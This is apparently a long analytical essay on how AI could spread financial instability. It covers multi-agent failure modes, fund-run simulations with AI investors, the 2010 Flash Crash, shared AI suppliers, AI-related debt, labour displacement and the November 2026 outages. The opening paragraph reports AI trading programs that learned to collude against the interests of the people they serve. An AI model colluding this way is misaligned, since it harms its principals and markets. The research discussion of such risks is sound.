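Agents can also fail together without sharing a fault, because of how they respond to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways, as when two banks' agents each wait for the other's confirmation before sending a payment. In *conflict*, their goals differ and each agent's efforts harm the others. In *collusion*, they cooperate against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. The Brussels Times article *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), has cited a simulated market where AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating.

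Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a simulated road on which two AI drivers must make way for an emergency vehicle. Models trained on different countries' driving conventions blocked the road far more often than models without this specialised training. Each specialised model would have done well among drivers trained the same way. Diversity can therefore cause failures too, because systems different enough to avoid a shared fault may also follow different conventions.

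*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mutual fund whose investors are all AI agents. Each decides independently whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do, and if it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone redeems. In between, the outcome depends on what investors expect of each other, because it makes sense for each to keep its shares if it expects the others to do so, and to redeem if it expects many others to redeem.

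Some of the agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. All of these agents redeemed, even when the economy was strong and they had no good reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one.

For example, suppose staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8, while redeeming always pays 1. An agent that has learned the correct average should stay. But if it updates its estimate by moving halfway towards each new result, one bad result lowers the estimate from 1.8 to 0.9, which is less than 1, so the agent redeems. Unless it sometimes tries staying again, it will never see the good results that would correct its mistake.

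The other agents were large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. None of them redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, some redeemed and others did not, because identical models with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action. The Q-learning agents did not respond to this information.

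In the experiment, identical language models behaved differently from each other, while independent Q-learning agents all made the same mistake. The risk depends on whether systems respond alike to the same event, and a shared supplier is only a rough guide to that. The results come from a very simple game, though, and real investors have other information and different reasons to sell. AI also makes few such decisions alone at present. According to The Brussels Times, only 5 per cent of asset managers in a survey this year gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations.

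### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Older trading programs have already caused a breakdown of this kind. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

The trouble began in futures contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

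| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, have bought some of the contracts and start selling them. The price falls about 3 per cent in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 | Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. |
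| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's automatic safeguard halts trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price soon starts to recover. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The program treated high volume as a sign that the market had plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. If each contract the program sold changed hands five times, it would add five to the volume, and the program would respond by selling 0.45 more contracts. With this feedback gain of 0.45, the program would end up selling about 1.8 times as much as it otherwise would have. If each contract changed hands twelve times, the gain would be 1.08, and the program's sales would keep growing until it ran out of contracts or something stopped it.

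The fall spread to shares because many firms trade futures and shares together. Their systems automatically paused trading when prices moved too far. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had hardly any buyers left. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

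The regulators considered the mutual fund company's program a major cause of the crash, but the futures exchange disputed their account. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Neither explanation shows that a single cause was decisive. An order of 75,000 contracts does not necessarily cause a crash, and investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts.

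The five-second halt worked because it broke the loop. The high-frequency traders stopped passing contracts to one another, and other firms' computers had time to place orders. Nobody needed to diagnose the problem or meet to discuss it. But the halt covered only futures, and some shares kept falling for several minutes afterwards.

The main reason the crash did not become a lasting crisis was that the companies were worth about as much at three o'clock as at half past two, so buyers had good reason to return. The exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. The main index of leading shares fell about 9 per cent at its lowest but closed about 3 per cent down.

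Payments would be harder to rescue than share trading by pausing the system and cancelling transactions. Few people are harmed if they can't trade shares for five seconds, but stopping payments causes the kind of harm a rescue is meant to prevent. Cancelling a trade also puts both sides back where they were, whereas a worker whose wage payment is cancelled may be unable to pay rent.

Safeguards can also interact. After 2010, regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares. On 24 August 2015, another turbulent day, these pauses stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it hard to work out what many of the funds were worth. This is consistent with Perrow's theory, though markets recovered from that day too.

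### What financial authorities have warned about

Financial authorities now worry more about the suppliers that banks share than about trading programs. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, pointed out that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models (FSB, 2025). It proposed ways to measure how critical and concentrated these suppliers are and how easily a bank could replace them. Ease of replacement is especially important because two banks that use the same supplier are much safer if both can switch within a day.

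The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with a paper by Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. For instance, if one bank used a model to score loans and another used it to detect fraud, both tasks would stop if the model stopped working. Banks are also exposed through their borrowers, who may depend on the same suppliers. The paper called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

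Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, published by the ECB, that concentration among suppliers could increase operational risk and that widespread use of AI could make investors act alike. Adoption has grown since then, and The Brussels Times reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks now use generative AI, though they may not all depend on it.

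Europe saw a small example in June 2026, when an American export-control directive covering two advanced models led their supplier to suspend access. Vesti.bg's *ЕЦБ предупреждава* identifies the supplier as Anthropic. Customers across Europe lost both models at the same time, though nothing was wrong with either. Thorough testing would not have protected a bank from the loss. The Brussels Times reports that one model returned weeks later, while access to the other remained limited to organisations that the American government had vetted.

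In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Summarizing his letter, FSB (2026) called the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk the most immediate concern. Bailey warned that these models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to "undermine market confidence system-wide", in the FSB's words. He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. He also told firms to prepare for disruption at several of them at once, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*.

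AI can tighten coupling by shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its consequences. European regulators have warned that the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours, according to The Brussels Times. A security team that needs three days to install a fix would then no longer be fast enough. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws sooner, so the net effect depends partly on whether banks can install repairs as quickly as AI finds the flaws.

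These warnings deserve weight because the institutions can see supervisory data that outsiders can't. The danger is plausible, but we can't infer from the number of banks that share a supplier what fraction of their failures would be shared.

### The case for sharing

Shared systems have large advantages. A supplier that serves several hundred banks can afford a better security team than any small bank, and it can fix a flaw for all of them at once. If each bank had its own model, some would leave known flaws open for months. Regulators can also inspect a handful of suppliers much more thoroughly than hundreds of separate systems. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* notes that British rules give regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose disruption could affect several financial institutions.

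Suppose five banks can either run separate agents that each fail independently on 1 per cent of days, or share one that fails on 0.1 per cent. The banks together lose an average of 0.05 bank-days of service per day with separate agents and 0.005, a tenth as much, with the shared one. The shared agent is better unless a day with all five banks down does more than ten times as much harm as five separate days with one bank down on each.

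For many uses of AI, such as banks' marketing chatbots, five failures on the same day would do little more harm than five on different days. For payments, simultaneous failures may well be more than ten times as harmful as separate ones, because customers can switch to another bank only if another bank is working. The case for separate systems is therefore strong for a few critical services and weak for most others.

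The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 shows that a shared supplier can both spread a fault widely and withdraw it quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, much faster than hundreds of separate companies could have coordinated a repair. Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by then. Many needed repair by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

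AI models that run on the supplier's computers should be easier to restore, since the supplier can bring back the previous version without visiting customers' offices. The supplier can also release an update to three banks first and wait a day before sending it to the several hundred others. This staged release would catch an update that fails immediately, but not one that works normally until a particular date or a sudden market fall, when every bank's copy would meet the same conditions at once.

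## How debt and lost wages could turn a setback into a crisis

Withdrawing a faulty update stops the fault but doesn't repay the losses it caused. A firm that has lost money may miss loan payments or lay off staff, which reduces the income of its lenders and of the shops where those staff used to spend. Losses can therefore keep spreading after engineers have fixed the fault.

### How much a loop adds

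How far the losses spread depends on the feedback gain of the loop. If the initial loss is S and the gain is g, the first round adds gS, the next adds g²S, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

S + gS + g²S + … = S / (1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the initial loss, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Small errors in the gain matter much more when the gain is high. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total loss by about a tenth, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

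The length of each round also matters. With a gain of 0.9, the initial loss and the first four rounds make up only 41 per cent of the total. A government would therefore have a year to act before most of the damage occurs if each round takes three months, but only forty minutes if each takes ten minutes.

### Borrowing to build AI

AI companies pay for chips and data centres long before they know how much customers will spend, so they borrow and sign long contracts. If revenue then seems likely to fall short, lenders charge higher interest or refuse new loans. Weaker firms cancel orders, their suppliers earn less, and lenders become even more cautious.

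The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, examined this borrowing in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. Schroeder (2026) reports in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. This was nearly a third of all new debt from non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 per cent three years earlier.

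Debt is only part of what seven large technology companies have promised to pay. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* lists them as Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. In the second quarter of 2026, they had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets, more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments, and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, according to Fed figures in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The guarantees, commitments and leases have grown faster than the debt (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026).

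The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, and it includes distant payments at full value, so it isn't directly comparable with debt. At 5 per cent interest, $100 due in 15 years is worth only about $48 today. Some of the guarantees may never cost anything. Suppose a small developer borrows $10 billion to fill a data centre with chips, and a large technology company promises the lender that the chips will still be worth $4 billion in four years. If they sell for $5 billion, the large company pays nothing, and if they sell for $1 billion, it pays $3 billion. A slump in AI would lower the price of everybody's chips at once, so many such guarantees would come due together.

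According to the Fed, the largest firms could absorb the losses and protect everyone else, or they could turn out to be far more exposed than their balance sheets suggest. The outcome could also differ from firm to firm.

Some cloud companies and chipmakers also buy shares in AI start-ups, which use the money to rent or buy computing power from the same companies. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, put these investments at more than $100 billion so far in a speech reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. Suppose outside investors give start-ups $10 billion for chips, and the chipmaker puts half of whatever it earns back into the start-ups, which spend that on chips too. Each dollar of sales then leads to another 50 cents of sales, a gain of 0.5, so the chipmaker's total sales reach $20 billion. If the outside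 investors leave, all $20 billion of sales disappear. The real gain is probably much lower, since Barr described the investments as small for the large companies, though critical for the start-ups.

### Forced selling

Barr was "less concerned about direct losses", because debt still pays for only a limited part of the boom. He worried more about hedge funds that borrow to buy shares. Schroeder reports that their borrowing relative to their own money is the highest since the Fed's records began in 2013.

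Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money and borrows $40 million to hold $50 million of shares, five times its own money. If share prices fall 4 per cent, it loses $2 million and has $8 million of its own money left. At the same ratio it can hold only $40 million of shares, so it has to sell $8 million worth. If similar sales by other funds push prices down another 2 per cent, the gain is 0.5, meaning each fall is half the size of the one before, and prices end up about 8 per cent lower. If the sales push prices down another 4 per cent, the gain is 1, and the selling continues until other buyers step in or the funds have nothing left to sell.

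AI could also make such loops faster. TNOnline's *Fed* (2026) reports Barr's warning that customers' AI agents could move deposits out of a bank as soon as they detected signs of trouble. Even if the same share of customers left in each round, a run that used to take days might take minutes. The bank would then have less time to borrow or reassure anyone.

### Would an AI bust spread?

The strongest reason for concern is the number of lenders involved. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI boom, including exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities. Exposure is not the same as expected loss, though. An electricity company that supplies data centres will probably still repay its loans if AI disappoints. A loss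 of 5 per cent of the full amount would be $50 billion, spread across several very large banks. Barr considers the banks' high capital a "bulwark".

American companies and households have also been borrowing less relative to the size of the economy, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026), which summarises the Fed's previous report. A household with little debt can keep its home even if its shares fall in value.

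Barr and the Fed compare the AI boom with the broadband and telecoms boom of the late 1990s. By Barr's account, total spending and borrowing have not yet overtaken that boom, but may do so soon. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because the recession of 2001, which followed that boom, was mild for consumers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) notes that American consumption fell by only 0.3 per cent in that recession, compared with 5.0 per cent in 2007–09. Much of the loss in 2001 fell on shareholders, while in 2007–09 it reached banks and homeowners. The AI boom still looks more like the telecoms boom, but each year of heavy borrowing moves more of the potential loss from shareholders to lenders.

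Of 23 market contacts surveyed for the Fed's report in September and October, 87 per cent named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in the spring. WICPA's *Fed survey* gives 30 per cent for November 2025. The increase shows that worry has spread quickly among people who follow markets professionally. This is the report's best-known finding but also its weakest evidence, because 87 per cent of 23 is only 20 people, and they named risks without saying how likely they were.

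Credit shows early signs of tightening. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that after a recent selloff some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI loans, and some companies shelved planned bond sales. The loop would begin this way, but the pullback could also be sensible caution by lenders. A better test will come between 2027 and 2029, when weaker borrowers have to replace loans that fall due. The credit rating agency Moody's has warned that they may struggle to do so.

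### The displacement spiral

Lost wages can lead to more lost wages even if AI is a commercial success. Chen, an engineer at New York University, calls this the displacement spiral. A firm replaces staff with AI to save money. The former staff spend less, so other firms sell less and replace their own staff to protect their profits. Each decision makes sense for the firm that makes it, because few of its customers are its former employees.

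Chen tests how bad this could become, and calls the result a stress test, not a forecast. In simplified form, the model says

change in workers' share of income = −df − βπ + ρ

Here df is the direct loss from replacing workers, which depends on how far firms have adopted AI (d) and how strongly AI substitutes for labour (f). The term βπ is the feedback. When sales fall short of expectations by a proportion π, firms cut costs by replacing more workers, and β measures how strongly they react. The last term, ρ, is the income from new tasks, such as checking an AI's work or selling a service that used to be too expensive to offer.

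The model has three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, workers' share of income holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly, the share falls and then levels off. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the feedback outweighs everything else and the share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes. Chen assumes that the rate at which new tasks appear grows more slowly than AI's capability. Apart from a small constant, quadrupling capability only doubles that rate.

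Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that new tasks have roughly offset automation in the past. The main question is whether they will do so again. Chen gives two reasons for doubt. AI may improve faster than people can retrain, and it takes over mental work, where most new tasks used to appear. But many jobs depend on physical work, a licence or personal trust, and in some of them AI could increase the demand for people. For example, hospitals may need more surgeons if AI finds more tumours.

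### Chen's numbers

Chen assumes that workers spend 85 cents less for each dollar of income they lose, and that firms respond to each dollar of lost sales by cutting workers' income by a further 30 cents. The gain is therefore roughly 0.85 × 0.30, or about 0.26, which would make the total loss about a third larger than the initial one. This is only an approximation, since the model runs continuously instead of in rounds, but it suggests that the losses would eventually level off.

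Chen's formula for the threshold points the same way. Without new tasks, it is

g* = f′ × (1 − βc) / (βc)

where f′ is 0.15 and βc is the 0.26 just calculated. The threshold is then about 0.44, so AI capability would have to grow by about 44 per cent a year for the spiral to become explosive, and new tasks raise the figure a little further. But Chen presents a scenario with growth of 40 per cent a year as an example of explosive decline. By the paper's own formula it should settle down. The proof adds to the doubt, because with the paper's values its test for stability comes out at about −0.37, and a negative result means that disturbances die out.

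It is also unclear what 40 per cent growth in AI capability would mean. If capability is the length of tasks an agent can complete, and that length doubles every four months, capability grows eightfold in a year and its growth passed the threshold long ago. Capability grows by less than 10 per cent a year if it is measured by the score on Epoch's index. Lewis's objection to such scales applies here too, so the outcome in Chen's model depends on a number that nobody can measure.

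The simulations are still useful for showing the size of a possible loss.

| | Fall in American consumption |
|---|---|
| Recession of 2001 | 0.3% |
| Recession of 2007–09 | 5.0% |
| Early 2020, during COVID-19 lockdowns | 17.1% |
| Chen's rapid scenario (20% growth a year) | 5–12% over ten years |
| Chen's extreme scenario (40% growth a year) | 15–30% over ten years |

The fall in the rapid scenario is similar in size to that of 2007–09, but it happens over ten years, which gives people and governments much longer to respond. In a third scenario, with growth of 5 per cent a year, workers' share of income declines gradually, roughly as it has in recent decades.

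Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of assumptions. In the median run, new tasks made up for the lost ones, while about 14 per cent of runs ended with demand more than 30 per cent too low. That share depends on which assumptions Chen allowed and how often the simulation drew them, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. The model produces a disaster only under an unusual combination of conditions, mainly rapid adoption and few new tasks.

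One assumption clearly makes the results too severe, as Chen acknowledges. In the model, owners of capital spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, but published estimates are 30 to 40 cents. If workers' share of income falls from 56 to 46 per cent and total income stays the same, consumption drops by about 13 per cent in the model, but by only about 8 per cent if owners spend 35 cents of each extra dollar.

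### From wages to mortgages

Lost wages do more damage when people have debts. Chen estimates the chance that a borrower will default as

P = Φ(−ln r / σ)

where r is income divided by debt payments, σ is how much income varies, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. For a borrower whose income is one and a half times the payments, with σ at 0.20, the chance is about 2 per cent a year. If income falls by 20 per cent for good, the chance rises to about 18 per cent, and if it falls by 30 per cent, to about 40 per cent.

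The formula leaves out savings, a partner's income and help from the bank, so the true figures would probably be lower. But it shows why a lender could judge a loan correctly and still lose money. A programmer with an excellent credit record was a safe borrower when the bank approved her mortgage, but became a risky one when pay in her profession fell by a fifth.

Well-paid workers matter especially because they spend so much. The top fifth of American earners account for roughly 59 per cent of consumption, though estimates range from 47 to 65 per cent. If that group loses 10 per cent of its income and cuts its spending in proportion, total consumption falls by about 6 per cent, even if nobody else loses income.

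According to Chen, such losses become a general mortgage crisis only if the income is lost permanently, many borrowers lose it at the same time, and they can't renegotiate their loans. AI could cause the first two, but the third depends on interest rates and house prices. Even a severe local crisis need not become a national one. Chen cites Detroit, where house prices fell by 40 per cent and foreclosures tripled when the car industry collapsed in the 2000s.

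### A fictional crisis in 2028

The most widely discussed account of the spiral is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028 about a "Global Intelligence Crisis". It is presented as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and American share prices are 38 per cent below their peak of October 2026.

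The crisis begins when AI agents become so good at programming that companies threaten to build their own software instead of renewing their subscriptions. Software firms lose revenue, lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers lay off staff too and need fewer subscriptions. By 2027 consumers' AI agents compare every price and avoid every fee, which ruins travel sites, insurance brokers and other middlemen. Laid-off professionals take lower-paid work, which pushes down wages there as well. One former product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber and earns $45,000. Software companies default on their loans, the stock market crashes in November 2027, and lenders begin to doubt even the safest mortgages.

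The scenario's main claim is that the loop has "no natural brake". Ordinary recessions tend to end because companies run down their inventories and have to order again, or because low interest rates encourage building. In the scenario, AI continues to improve during the slump, so firms always have a reason to lay off more workers.

The scenario's own example suggests a limit on how far spending would fall. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million it no longer pays its staff, half goes to AI suppliers, who pay engineers, builders and electricity companies. The other half goes to shareholders, or to customers through lower prices. The machines' owners spend money on luxuries, even if the machines, as the scenario jokes, do not. Total spending may still fall, because owners save more than workers, but by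 much less than $30 million.

Falling prices also limit the damage, and Chen's paper discusses them as a competing mechanism. If AI makes goods cheaper, each dollar people earn buys more, but their mortgage payments don't fall with prices. Suppose a household earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 of it on its mortgage. If wages and prices both fall by 10 per cent, it has $60,000 left after the mortgage instead of $70,000. At the lower prices, that $60,000 buys what about $66,700 bought before, so the household is about 5 per cent worse off, which is far from ruinous.

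CitriniResearch anticipates the objection that new jobs will appear. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. CitriniResearch answers that AI will be able to do the new jobs too. That answer would be strong if AI could do nearly all work at low cost and without supervision, but it is much weaker if agents still fail on a fifth of fairly short tasks in real companies, as Naam estimates. The scenario depends on both very capable AI and very fast adoption, and even then its two-year timetable leaves little room for delays.

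Chen's model isn't independent support for the scenario, because it appeared 17 days later and shares much of the scenario's vocabulary, including "Ghost GDP", a term for output that grows without adding to workers' income. But its equations help show which parts of the scenario depend on extreme assumptions.

### What has happened to jobs

Overall unemployment showed no sign of the spiral in early 2026. It was 4.3 per cent in April, about the same as the previous summer, according to a central banker's speech on the Bank for International Settlements website. In November, the Fed's Barr said AI had displaced relatively few workers and was creating some new occupations, as Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* reports.

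Barr did see signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers. The main evidence comes from Stanford's "Canaries" study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Its August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. That gap is large, but it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young people lost their jobs, since it also widens when employment rises among their peers.

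The pattern fits one way the spiral could start. A firm that stops hiring reduces the wages it will pay in the future without laying anyone off, so the change doesn't appear in layoff statistics. But people in their early twenties earn and spend relatively little. The spiral would become dangerous only if AI displaced the well-paid professionals who account for most consumption, and neither Barr nor the Stanford update reports that this has happened on a large scale.

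The evidence on wages is similarly mixed. In the model paper, Chen compares 22 groups of occupations and finds that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But wages in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. After Chen subtracts the earlier difference, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Employment didn't fall measurably in the more exposed groups.

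The most worrying figure is workers' share of American national income, which fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Barr said that measurement problems explained some of the fall, but he still saw a clear decline. The share began falling in 2001, so AI cannot explain most of the decline. The share can also fall while workers become richer. If total income grows by 4 per cent and wages by 2 per cent, workers' share drops from 54 to about 53 per cent, but they have more to spend. The spiral requires wages to fall, or at least to grow much more slowly than firms expect.

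Employment data are less useful for judging the risk of an investment bust, because a boom creates jobs until it ends. Schroeder reports that the Fed found AI investment was an important source of American growth in 2026. Some builders, electricians and chip designers have work today because of spending that could stop within a few months.

### When AI disappoints and when it succeeds

An investment bust begins when AI earns less than investors expected, while the displacement spiral begins when AI works well enough to replace people. In February 2026 Barr urged policymakers to prepare for both, though he thought the economy was closest to a third possibility, in which AI gradually raises productivity without mass layoffs (National Mortgage News, *Fed's Barr outlines AI risks to finance, labor market*).

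The evidence for each loop should be weighed separately, because good news about AI's abilities makes the spiral more plausible and a bust less so. A forecaster who gives each a 20 per cent chance and believes they cannot happen together should put the chance of at least one at 40 per cent, but no single event will make both more likely.

The two can overlap, though, because AI can be useful to its users and still lose money for its investors. If several developers offer similar models, competition may push prices so low that none can repay its debts. The bank could then replace its clerks with a cheap agent even as the agent's developers went bankrupt. One loop could also start the other if a fall in AI shares caused a recession and firms short of money replaced staff with existing AI. In Chen's model, firms react to lost sales in the same way whatever the cause.

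A bust would probably slow AI progress too, which could interrupt the sequence at its first stage. Barr expects a sharp correction to cut spending on infrastructure, and developers need that infrastructure to train larger models. If the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can do rose from four months to eight, that length would grow 8-fold instead of 64-fold in the two years a regulator might need to write a rule.

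But a bust would not reduce existing dependence, and it could itself be the shock. If the bank's supplier goes bankrupt and switches off its computers, the bank loses its agent whether or not it has found a replacement. Without clerks, it needs 120 days to restore manual checks. A developer trying to avoid bankruptcy would also have a strong reason to spend less on safety, and customers would not immediately notice if it halved the computing power it uses to monitor its agents.

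## The outages of November 2026 as a test case

Seven large organisations had computer failures between Thursday 12 November and Tuesday 17 November 2026. The organisations and the American government reported no evidence of a single attacker or of AI agents running out of control, though many people suspected one or the other. The episode lets us compare parts of the sequence, including how a fault spreads and how quickly people can stop it, with real events.

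### Seven failures in six days

An Associated Press overview carried by KSL covers all seven. The table adds details from the organisations' own statements.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft | Email and related services, for almost 24 hours | A hidden Windows defect that showed itself under heavy load |
| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional control centres | A flood of messages after a contractor installed a router |
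| 16 Nov | United Airlines | Pilots' apps, for about 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, including some to other banks | A software bug in internal hardware systems |
| 17 Nov | Apple | Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 Nov | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance |

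The overview dates Microsoft's outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives 12 November. The trouble began with a change to the gateway servers that connect customers to their mailboxes. Microsoft started rolling it out in July, and it caused no visible problems for more than three months. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores.

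Three things then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic safeguard moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also handled email. About 14 per cent of the gateway's servers were offline, and the North American working day was reaching its peak. Microsoft says the gateway could normally have coped with all three at once. Because of the defect, servers began to freeze, and the system passed their traffic to the others, which then froze too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80 per cent stopped responding in under two hours. If 80 per cent of servers stop, each of the others has to handle five times its usual share. Microsoft took about three hours to work out that it was short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic.

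The FAA's failure also had several causes, and the people involved still disagree about them. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the account that Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and had trouble configuring it because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line, but he "forced it through". This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the national network. KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

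The technician's employer, L3Harris, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent switch from copper to fibre made worse. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed "our vendor's error" and said the router itself was sound. He admitted that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better and asked his department's inspector general to investigate. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that 68 earlier installations had caused no incident, so a new router alone was not enough to bring down the network.

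Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the instability began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and that air traffic returned at 8:15 pm. Counts of cancelled flights range from more than 2,000 in Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* to more than 12,000 in Deutscher's (2026) *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* and more than 18,000 over three days in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The Straits Times count is the latest, and the article also reports that over 1.5 million passengers were affected. The lower counts probably cover less time, since airlines kept cancelling flights during the recovery.

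### Repairs in a hurry

Some security specialists and politicians suspect that AI contributed indirectly to the outages, by forcing organisations to repair their software too fast. Deutscher reports that the most advanced AI models have found thousands of software flaws in the past few months. In October, AI helped to find sweeping flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, which led to urgent calls for updates.

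A published fix also shows attackers where the old flaw was. Google has warned that hackers now use AI to scan new updates, work out which flaw each one repairs and build an attack on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. This endangers anyone who has not yet installed the update. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt says in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* that only a few months ago, security teams would have tested updates for longer and introduced them gradually.

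A hypothetical agency that installs ten fixes a month, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an outage, can expect an outage every 20 months. If it has to install 40 a month and cuts its testing, so that the chance doubles to 1 per cent, it can expect one every two and a half months.

The agency may still be right to hurry. Suppose a week of testing would cut the risk of an outage from 1 to 0.5 per cent, but hackers have a 2 per cent chance of exploiting the flaw during that week. Installing the fix at once is the better choice unless an outage does more than four times as much damage as a break-in. Hurrying could therefore lead to more outages but fewer break-ins. Senator Mark Warner took roughly this view of the November failures, calling them probable "unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer".

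The evidence for this mechanism is good in only one of the seven cases, the NSA outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems, including some at the NSA, to "not come back up". The agency's statement mentions only routine maintenance, which is compatible with his account. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a blog post that lists nine failures from that week, finds explicit reports of such patching only for the NSA.

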